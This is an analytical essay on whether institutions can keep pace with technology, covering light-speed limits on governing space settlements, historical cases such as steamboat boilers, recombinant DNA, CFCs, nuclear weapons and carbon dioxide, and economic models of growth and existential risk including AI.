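Most of the delay in an institution's response comes from politics and procedure, which people can speed up. In a society spread around a star or between stars, some of the delay would come from the speed of light, which is fixed.

### Size against speed

The larger a computer is, the longer its parts wait for one another. Sandberg measures this with the ratio

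S = length / (signal speed × time per step),

which is the number of steps one part can take while a signal crosses the whole system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, and a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second per step. S is then about 1, and the brain can act as a unit.

Sandberg sketches a planet-sized computer as a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, whose parts take a trillionth of a second per step. A signal would take about 40 billion steps to cross the ball. It could travel only 0.3 millimetres in one step, so the computer would consist of a vast number of tiny units that do most of their work alone.

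A compact computer has shorter signal delays but less surface for shedding heat. At 4 kelvins, the temperature Sandberg chose for a ball-shaped computer, the ball can radiate enough heat to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. A Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun could erase 30 trillion times as many, but a signal between two of its parts would take 660 seconds on average, compared with a few hundredths of a second in the ball.

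The brain is one possible model for coping with such delays. Its lower levels handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower, higher levels step in when needed. Sandberg suggests that a much larger mind could have more of these levels. The highest would set general directions and leave the details to parts it could not supervise in time, much as a federal government leaves most decisions to its states.

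A delay feels longer to a mind that runs faster. A mind whose parts switched in a nanosecond, rather than the millisecond a neuron takes, might think a million times faster than a person, though nobody has built one.

| Distance | Time light takes | Time experienced by a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Across a swarm twice as wide as Earth's distance from the Sun | 17 minutes | 32 years |
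| Earth to Pluto | about 5 hours | about 570 years |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at ordinary speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. A mind running a million times faster would have to fit within about 30 metres to avoid the same delays. A swarm of such minds would therefore be a society of separate individuals, and one of them could experience a 64-year wait for an answer from the far side of the swarm.

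### What physics rules out

Whether these delays prevent central government depends on how fast what it governs changes. Under the delay threshold in the previous section, a correction must reach a problem that doubles every year within 1.44 years. The longest round trip in the swarm takes 33 minutes, so light delay would hardly matter. But if a problem doubled once per year as the fast minds experience it, it would double every 32 seconds of ordinary time. An authority would then have about 45 seconds to learn of the problem and respond, which is impossible from more than 7 million kilometres away, less than a twentieth of Earth's distance from the Sun.

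Most physical dangers in a swarm would travel much more slowly than a radio warning. Debris moving at 30 kilometres a second, roughly Earth's speed around the Sun, would take 10,000 times as long to cover the same distance. But laser beams and malicious software could arrive as soon as the warning did.

Sending a message to the nearest star and getting an answer takes eight and a half years. By the same threshold, Earth could in principle correct a problem there that grew by less than about 12% a year, if Earth decided instantly and the people there obeyed. Physics therefore rules out fast central command either between stars or over fast minds within a single swarm. It allows slower kinds of rule, and we cannot infer from it whether the settlements would fight.

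### Whether expansion leads to war

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that long before anyone reaches another star, colonies on Mars and the asteroids would probably become independent powers highly prone to total war. Settlers would need to move asteroids for mining, and anyone able to do that could also aim one at Earth, with a destructive potential millions of times that of all nuclear weapons. Cody Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022) explains that Earth's strong gravity would make it easy to hit and hard to defend. Deudney wants humanity not to settle space for at least the next few centuries.

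Light delay plays little part in Deudney's argument. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), the planetary scientist Ian Crawford uses one of Deudney's own concepts to dispute that argument. Deudney calls communication time "effective distance", and by this measure the Solar System is smaller than the thirteen American states were in 1787. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. Crawford concludes that a federal government could cover the whole Solar System.

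That is right about messages, but a government sometimes has to send police or troops as well. With current rockets, a trip to Mars takes six months or more, so in travel time Mars is much further away than Georgia was.

The philosopher Émile Torres extended the pessimistic case to other stars in a 2018 Nautilus article. Torres argued that people in isolated settlements would evolve, re-engineer their bodies and minds, and develop their own ideologies until the settlements no longer understood or trusted one another. Each would arm itself for defense, and the others would see its weapons as a threat and arm too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

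People within a country escape the dilemma by accepting a common authority with the power to stop violence, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres doubts that a Leviathan could work between stars. A call for help from 20 light years away takes 20 years to arrive, and a ship responding at a quarter of the speed of light takes another 80 years to get there. Deterrence might also fail, because the victim of an attack could not be sure which of many civilizations to retaliate against.

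The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018) that an invader would have to carry its forces across light years, while the defenders could draw on everything in their own system and destroy whatever the invader had come to take. Plunder would also make no sense while billions of stars were undefended. Ćirković also thinks that aggression is a product of natural selection, which engineered minds would leave behind.

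This is a good answer to the fear of conquest but a weaker one to the security dilemma. A civilization that attacks out of fear does not want loot, and it may be content to destroy its neighbour from a distance. Predicting that engineered minds will be peaceful is also as much a guess about motives as predicting that they will be afraid. The only part of Torres's argument that follows from physics is that help would arrive late. Isolated settlements would probably come to differ, but whether that led to war would depend on what they wanted and whether attack was easier than defence, and nobody knows either.

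### The race for empty stars

Settlers could also end up with a future none of them wanted without fighting at all. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists who compete only to reach empty star systems first. Each colony gathers resources and launches ships, and the survivors found new colonies that do the same. In simplified form, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

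G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources it has gathered, C is the cost of a ship and A is the number of ships it must launch for one to survive.

If G is more than 1, a colony could have left earlier with fewer ships and still replaced itself. Colonists who do leave earlier claim the next systems first, so over many generations they take over the frontier, and G there falls to 1. A colony might launch a thousand ships and lose all but one. Settlers can choose to stay and enjoy what they have built, but their descendants will not be at the frontier.

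Natural selection of this kind needs only variety and copying, so it could also act on engineered minds. This counts against Ćirković's optimism. But the result is less bleak than Hanson's title suggests. The model predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources behind the frontier, and it does not estimate what share of all resources the race would use up.

Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, whereas sending ships straight to distant targets would involve only a few generations. That leaves less time for the fastest settlers to crowd out the rest.

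Hanson also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to a system before someone arrives there. Light speed makes this plausible once the ships have scattered, but before departure the settlers are together and can still make an agreement. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Governors ruling by sailing ship

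European empires offer some evidence about what a distant government can control. In the eighteenth century a ship from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, and a letter from Madrid could take more than a year to reach Manila by way of Mexico.

Delays like these made it impossible to manage a crisis from the capital. A British force captured Manila in October 1762, before the Spanish authorities there had received official word that Britain and Spain were at war. The two countries made peace in February 1763 without knowing the city had fallen, and the British did not leave until 1764.

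Capitals also struggled to restrain their own governors. In 1784 the British Parliament declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, nevertheless fought several wars and took large territories. The East India Company's directors objected to the cost, and Wellesley was replaced in 1805, but Britain kept most of the land.

Spain let an official who thought a royal order was unworkable declare "I obey but do not comply" and suspend it while he appealed to the king. In 1542 the Crown issued laws to limit colonists' power over indigenous people. Officials in Mexico suspended the most unpopular parts and avoided a revolt. The viceroy of Peru enforced them, and rebel colonists killed him in 1546. The Crown gave way on some of the laws, and its next envoy had defeated the rebels by 1548.

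The Crown had more success with matters that could wait. It chose the viceroys, restricted which ports could trade, and had judges investigate officials leaving their posts. Smuggling and corruption were common, but Spain still held most of its American empire for about three centuries. Rule could last despite slow communication if the centre left urgent decisions to people on the spot and judged them afterwards.

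Spain's methods of governing its American colonies relied on ties that might not exist between stars. A viceroy usually expected to go home, where the king could reward or punish him, and the colonies wanted European goods. An interstellar governor would probably never return, and a settlement able to survive the journey might need nothing from Earth. Spain could also send an army to Peru within a year or two, while one sent to another star might take a century.

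Ćirković compares communication delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires, and adds that longer lives would make the delays easier to bear. The comparison is fair for delays of years, but no empire waited decades for an answer. Minds that ran faster than ours would find the wait harder to bear, however long they lived.

The comparison with kings and their governors is too pessimistic in one respect. A king could not be sure his governors would follow instructions, but settlers could take along machines that enforced the same laws everywhere, much as exchanges' computers apply trading halts. Those laws would still need revision when something unexpected happened, and a revision sent from 20 light years away would arrive at least 40 years after the event that prompted it.

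### Rules that leave with the settlers

Crawford would place every settlement inside a federal union from the start. The union would guarantee basic rights and handle only what local governments could not. His model is the United States, where 37 new states joined the original thirteen under one constitution. He acknowledges the Civil War as an exception, but it is a serious one for a union between stars. The founders had left the dispute over slavery unresolved, and the United States survived because the federal government could send armies into the South, an option an interstellar union would not have.

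A common government across stars would also have much less to do, because a settlement that overheats its planet or fights a nuclear war does no physical harm to people at another star. Distance therefore removes most of the need for a common government as well as the means of running one, and local governments would be enough for nearly everything.

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, is concerned with the exceptions. One is self-replicating weapons that spread from star to star. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If each of N independent settlements has a probability p of starting such a disaster in a given century, the probability that at least one does is

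1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a million settlements and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the combined chance is 63% per century. Stone concludes that a system of government must spread with the settlers or ahead of them. It would have to be impossible to overthrow or evade, know every route to disaster, watch for all of them and have the power to intervene. Stone admits that this comes close to describing God and sounds very authoritarian.

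The conclusion depends heavily on p. If physics does not allow vacuum decay, no number of settlements can cause it, and Stone guesses there is only a 50% chance that it is possible. One commenter on the essay argues that a civilization with even a single Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to destroy unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong. If so, such disasters would be a remote risk instead of a near certainty, but the commenter offers little evidence that a swarm could fight off self-replicating weapons.

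Another commenter expects distance to protect some settlers, because probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would escape each other's disasters. But a disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch any slower probe. The accelerating expansion of the universe could prevent this only between galaxies so distant that it carries them permanently out of each other's reach.

Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people have solved these problems, but doubts that the first launch would be the point of no return. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take about 420 years to reach the nearest star. One travelling at 10% could leave 370 years later and still arrive first, so the original settlers might find a government already there, though they would not necessarily accept it.

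## What history shows about managed and runaway change

Nobody has governed a settlement around another star, so evidence about slow institutions and permanent loss of control has to come from Earth. The last two centuries of industrial history provide plenty of such evidence, but the famous cases are a poor sample.

### Technologies that nobody built

Historians write more about disasters such as Chernobyl and leaded petrol than about weapons that committees quietly cancelled, which may leave few records. This can make institutions look worse at managing dangerous technologies than they are. Suppose they manage 70% of these technologies well, but historians record only 10% of the successes and 90% of the failures. Successes would then make up about 21% of the recorded cases.

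Two collections try to correct this bias. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looks for "resisted technological temptations", cases where somebody gave up a valuable technology because of harm it might do to others. Its page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three cases it has investigated. Solar geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition has held up even experiments. Some countries gave up nuclear power worth billions of dollars a year. Drug companies and ethics boards have avoided most vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which AI Impacts thinks could have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. The page lists another 11 plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

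These cases show that societies can resist very large incentives, but not that they do so wisely, since AI Impacts estimates that restraint led to deaths in two of the three. The cases also don't show how often societies resist. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts found them by brainstorming, asking around and searching what others had written, rather than by listing all tempting technologies and counting how many were resisted.

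Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. The Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) sorts some of them by cause. Maas thinks the count is probably low, because many abandoned projects left no public record. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

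Sometimes an abandoned technology really couldn't do the job, or something better came along. Maas's list includes electric cars, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century. They lost partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. The list also includes Project West Ford, an American military plan to surround the Earth with copper needles that would reflect radio signals. The needles reached orbit in 1963 and worked. Astronomers protested and the military did not repeat the experiment, but communications satellites were about to make the needles unnecessary anyway.

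One of Maas's entries is more informative than the rest because it counts the programmes that produced a weapon as well as those that didn't. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries began or considered, most ended without a bomb. This is strong evidence against the idea that governments always build any powerful weapon they can.

### Steamboat boilers

The first federal safety law in the United States regulated steamboats. By one historian's estimate, boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. A common cause was that a boat's water pumps ran off the same shaft as its paddle wheels. When the boat stopped at a dock, the fires kept burning but the pumps stopped, so the water level in the boilers fell and the exposed metal overheated.

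States acted first. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and five other states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state and achieved almost nothing, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. River traffic crossed state lines, and Congress had the authority to regulate it. Congress was slow to act, partly because members doubted their constitutional power to regulate private property and disagreed about what caused the explosions, as *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) explains. A bill introduced after an explosion in New York harbour in 1824 died. After another explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, and its researchers blew some up in a quarry as part of their tests.

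In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Within months Congress passed a law that required inspections but set no standards for them. Inspectors earned their whole income from a $5 fee paid by the boat's owner, so they had little reason to fail a boat. A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service, licensed engineers and made inspectors test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

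Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance people travelled. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, the rate of explosions was about 65% lower than the earlier trend and other factors would predict. But the rate had already been falling, from about 0.044 explosions per million person-miles in the late 1820s to 0.009 around 1850. Builders had learned to make better boilers, and just before the 1852 law many owners had installed a separate pump that worked while the boat was docked. With only 36 years of data, Langlois and colleagues could not fully separate the law's effect from the effect of these improvements.

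Travel on these rivers grew more than twenty-fold between the mid-1820s and 1850, but the number of explosions only tripled, from about four a year to twelve. Harm grew much more slowly than the technology, so Congress had time to pass an ineffective law and then replace it. Congress took 28 years, counting from 1824, to produce an effective rule. The danger continued even then, and in 1865 the boilers of the overcrowded *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and more than 1,100 people died.

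### Recombinant DNA

Biologists acted before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a human gut bacterium. A colleague pointed out that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

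In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked laboratories around the world to hold off on the riskiest experiments. About 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976, about three years after the first public warning in 1973.

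The expected dangers did not appear, and the agency began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978. Four years later American regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria. Nobody can tell whether the precautions prevented an outbreak or whether none would have happened anyway, so the case is good evidence that institutions can act early but not that doing so saved lives.

The pause was also unusually easy to arrange. Only a small group of specialists could do the experiments, most of them knew one another, and they depended on the same few funders. Nobody had built a business on the technique yet. And the pause covered only people who were willing to join. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly started a huge programme to develop them, in which its scientists genetically engineered plague bacteria to resist antibiotics.

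### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had been used in refrigerators since the 1930s and later in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would make them release chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 based on this theory, before anyone had found a hole in the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

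The original Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. More usefully, it let governments tighten the limits as they learned more, and they soon changed the target to a complete phase-out. DuPont, the largest producer, could sell the replacement chemicals, and a fund paid for by rich countries helped poorer ones to switch. In November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund's next three years, nearly half carried over from earlier funding, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. The Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances.

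The damage to the ozone layer will outlast most of the people who caused it. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites the 2022 international assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 over most of the world. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) puts the Antarctic date in the 2070s, a century after the theory was proposed. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, mainly because of the weather. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, according to NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency.

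The treaty also has a gap because it exempts chemicals that factories use to make other products. Negotiators thought hardly any would leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found this use had grown by 163% since 2000 and that 3.6% of the material escapes, not the expected 0.5%. The leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

By restricting CFCs, governments probably avoided far greater ozone loss. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world where CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone.

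### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came less than a year after Hiroshima and failed. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards. No country would be able to veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

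Later agreements required much less. In 1954 fallout from an American nuclear test sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which helped turn public opinion against testing. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they were easiest to detect, but let countries keep testing underground. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors check their civilian reactors and fuel.

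In March 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The treaty was only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, since American protection persuaded some allies that they did not need their own, and American pressure stopped others. Still, the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome suggests that pessimists can overestimate how far a dangerous technology will spread.

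The number of nuclear warheads, by contrast, grew by more than 50% a year in the 1950s, from about 300 in 1950 to 22,000 in 1960. No treaty limited long-range missiles until 1972, and none required the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range arsenals until 1991. By then the world total had already passed its peak of about 70,000. It is now around 12,000, so people did regain some control, but only after about four decades in which a war could have killed hundreds of millions.

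Some of that control is weakening. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, nearly twice as many as five years earlier. Stopping the spread of the bomb still depends partly on force, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

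### Carbon dioxide

Scientists understood the basic problem of carbon dioxide well before they understood the threat to ozone. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 3.6 °C, within the range scientists accept today. Charles Keeling began measuring the gas continuously in Hawaii in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. It now contains more than 425.

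Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but fossil fuels and cement still emitted about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, more than six times as much as in 1950. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries failed to agree on the main pact at the UN's climate talks in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* (2026) calls this the first such failure since 2009. The United States had left the Paris Agreement in January and sent no delegation.

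Policy has had some effect. Emissions grew by about 2% a year in the decade to 2014 and have grown by less than 1% a year since. Britain's greenhouse-gas emissions are about half what they were in 1990. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN expected 3 to 3.5 °C of warming this century. Current national plans imply about 2.6 °C if countries carry them out.

Of the five cases, global warming comes closest to runaway change, because emissions have kept rising for decades while governments have tried to reduce them. The fit is imperfect because many of the people who want less warming also want cheap fuel, so part of the failure comes from their conflicting goals. In the delay model from earlier, a problem that grows by 2.5% a year leaves about 40 years for an effective response, and 70 years have passed since Plass's calculation.

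### What the successes have in common

| | Steamboat boilers | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could build or make it | Many boat owners, in one country | At first, a small number of laboratories | Mostly a few large chemical companies | Governments with advanced industry | Anyone who burns fuel |
| Ease of detection | Easy with a pressure test | Hard in a secret laboratory | Fairly easy from air samples | Easy for tests in the air, harder for hidden plants | Fairly easy from fuel records |
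| Substitutes | Better boilers and pumps | Weakened bacteria | Other chemicals, within years | An ally's protection, for some | Expensive until the 2010s |
| Who bears the harm | Passengers and crews | Laboratory staff, perhaps the public | Everyone | Everyone | Mostly later generations and poorer countries |
| Speed of growth | Travel: 15% a year, 1825 to 1851 | A few laboratories to hundreds within years | About 10% a year before 1974 | Warheads: over 50% a year in the 1950s; countries: one every eight years to 2006 | About 2.5% a year since 1950 |
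| Reversibility | No lasting damage beyond the deaths and injuries | Poor if a dangerous organism spread | About a century | Good for arsenals, none for a large war | Centuries |
| Lag | 28 years | 3 years, before any known harm | 13 years from the theory, 2 from the hole | 18 years for tests, 23 for spread | 70 years so far |
| Result | Success, after a failed law | Success in open research | Success, with slow recovery | Partial | Mostly failure |

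Of the factors in the table, cheap substitutes are the most closely associated with success. Speed of growth is less clearly related to it. Carbon dioxide emissions grew the most slowly but have been the least successfully controlled, so slow growth does not guarantee control. The number of nuclear warheads doubled about every 20 months in the 1950s, the only growth rate in the table close to those forecast for an AI-driven economy. No treaty covered warheads until long after that growth had slowed.

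Five cases cannot establish any of this. If a coin toss decided whether each case had some made-up feature, the chance that the feature would match the results perfectly, in one direction or the other, would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or one in 16. With six such features, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (15/16)^6, or 32%. The cases are also famous, and were chosen partly because their endings are known.

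Comparisons within a single case or between closely related cases are more reliable because fewer things differ. Congress passed two laws regulating the same boats on the same rivers, and only the one with real tests and independent inspectors worked. That suggests the quality of a rule can matter more than its date. CFCs and carbon dioxide both mix into the whole atmosphere, and the same governments negotiated over both in the same years, so the size mismatch alone cannot explain why the CFC treaty worked and the climate treaties mostly did not. The obvious difference is cost, because replacing CFCs meant changing some chemicals and equipment, while replacing fossil fuels means rebuilding most of the energy system.

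### Autonomous technology and momentum

Some writers would deny that institutions ever controlled technology. In *La Technique* (1954, translated as *The Technological Society*), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that competition leaves modern societies no real choice but to pick the most efficient method for everything, and that people then treat the side effects with more technology. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner gave this idea a more practical form, without claiming that machines have wills. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they already have. For instance, an electricity company that has built too many power stations may advertise to create a need for them.

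Ellul's theory fits carbon dioxide emissions quite well but fits the abandoned bomb programmes badly. A defender could reply that those countries found a more efficient way to be safe, or that replacing CFCs was just technology repairing technology, but then both restraint and its absence would confirm the theory, and it would predict nothing.

The historian Thomas Hughes gave a testable account of how technologies gain what he called "momentum". As a technology grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, investors and customers that depend on it. Society can shape the technology fairly easily at first, but the technology has more influence on society as it matures. His early example was the German chemical industry, which learned to run reactions at very high pressure during the First World War. Its engineers then looked for other uses for their skills and plants, and settled on making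 petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to sell, and in December 1933 Hitler's government signed a contract with the firm IG Farben that guaranteed a price for it.

Momentum explains much of the table. When biologists paused their work in 1974, there was almost no industry to object. CFC makers could keep their customers by selling them substitutes, but oil wells, pipelines and power stations last for decades, and their owners lose heavily if they close early. The theory is less able to explain why nuclear arsenals shrank by more than four-fifths despite the laboratories, armies and whole towns that supported them. It also predicts that steamboats would have been hard to regulate by 1852, yet western steamboat owners wanted a new inspection system, provided the government paid for it. Industries with momentum seem to resist rules that threaten their existence far more than rules that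 help customers trust them.

Belief in autonomous technology also has real consequences when influential people share it, even if it is false, according to the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, whose remark opens Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). A government that thinks a weapon is inevitable has a reason to build it first. False beliefs can also restrain people. According to *Paths Untaken*, English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them.

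### Failures that nobody could record

An optimist can read the five cases as evidence that institutions usually catch up, often after a disaster. The *Moselle*, the fallout of 1954 and the ozone hole each led to a law or treaty within months or years, and biologists acted without a disaster. Many people died because institutions were late, but institutions regained at least partial control in four of the five cases. On this reading, the third premise, that institutions are slow, is true, but the fourth, that slowness leads to permanent loss of control, is false. Carbon dioxide is then an unfinished case, and cheap solar power may be the substitute that lets the rules work.

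A pessimist can accept this history and still doubt that institutions will keep up. Before the steamboat safety law of 1852, a boiler explosion killed at most a few hundred people at a time, and Congress had nearly thirty years to learn from them. Institutions can learn from disasters only if the first ones are small enough to survive and far enough apart to leave time for a response. Those conditions might not hold for machines that copy themselves every few months.

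The pessimist's second argument is that only survivors can write history. If a technology had ever destroyed civilization, nobody would be here to add it to the table, so historians will find no such failure, however likely one was. In 2010 Ćirković, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of distortion the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose civilization has survived ten dangerous technologies, and that each had the same chance of destroying it, either 1% or 50%. The chance of surviving all ten is 90% if the risk was 1% each time, and 0.1% if it was 50%. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely might conclude from our survival that the lower one is 99.9% certain. But if survivors could only have observed that they survived, their survival is no evidence about the risk, and that person should stay at 50%.

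Philosophers disagree about whether our survival is evidence that past risks were low. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after fifty expert marksmen have fired at him. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still have good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risks were low.

The argument is also limited to failures that would have left few or no historians, a narrower scope than pessimists sometimes suggest. No steamboat explosion could have done that, so there is no reason to think boilers were more dangerous than the historical record shows. Among the five cases, the argument matters mainly for nuclear war and perhaps for an engineered disease. For the others, the simpler problem is that success in managing survivable dangers is weak evidence that we can manage unsurvivable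 ones.

Near misses are useful evidence because people survive to record them. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. The treaties of 1963 and 1968 were both in force at the time, but neither affected the outcome.

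## Whether to slow technology or speed up institutions

When technology outpaces institutions, a society can slow the technology or make the institutions faster. Slowing the technology keeps people exposed to existing dangers for longer, even though it sounds cautious. The Soviet warning system that raised a false alarm in 1983 would have been just as unreliable if all research had stopped that year. Economists have modelled this trade-off but disagree about whether to slow down.

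### Three models of growth and risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study existential risk, the chance that civilization ends or never recovers from a disaster. They object to models in which a society that stops growing is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, a stagnant society faces the same risk every year, so a catastrophe is almost certain eventually.

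Suppose the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology A. The risk that builds up while a society moves from one level to another is then

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where dA/dt is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the total, because the society spends half as long at each level.

Wealth provides a second argument for growth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they will give up a larger share of their income for safety. Yearly risk can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version calls an existential risk "Kuznets curve". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives their formula for the yearly risk as

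m = m̃ C^ε x^β,

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume instead of giving it up for safety, and m̃, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, output grows fourfold and x falls from 1 to 0.4, people consume 60% more than before while the yearly risk falls by 36%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. But in the first version of the model, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to safety research diminish quickly.

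The wealth argument also works only if someone can choose the level of safety for everyone. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, however rich they are. The objection is serious here because the third premise of the argument that technology will outrun institutions is that no institution can make such choices in time or on a large enough scale.

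Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast businesses should adopt a new technology. In their model, the new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it could not switch back. Society learns about the danger as time passes. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes disasters at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 27%, and after twenty, to 12%.

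In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the stakes rise before anyone knows whether it is safe. Businesses left to themselves adopt it too quickly when other people bear part of the harm. Applying one rule to all industries helps but is generally not enough.

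Their result depends on how people learn. The economist Joshua Gans noted that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, slow adoption means slow learning. In a separate model of research, Gans found that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody able to pay.

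Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers how much risk the gains from AI are worth. In his simplest version, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a yearly extinction risk δ, and society chooses when to stop using it. It should stop when another year's gain no longer covers the risk, which happens when

v = g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, society should continue until v reaches 10.

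How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, and each doubling of income halves the remaining gap (a common assumption), society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run about a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, society should never start using AI in either case.

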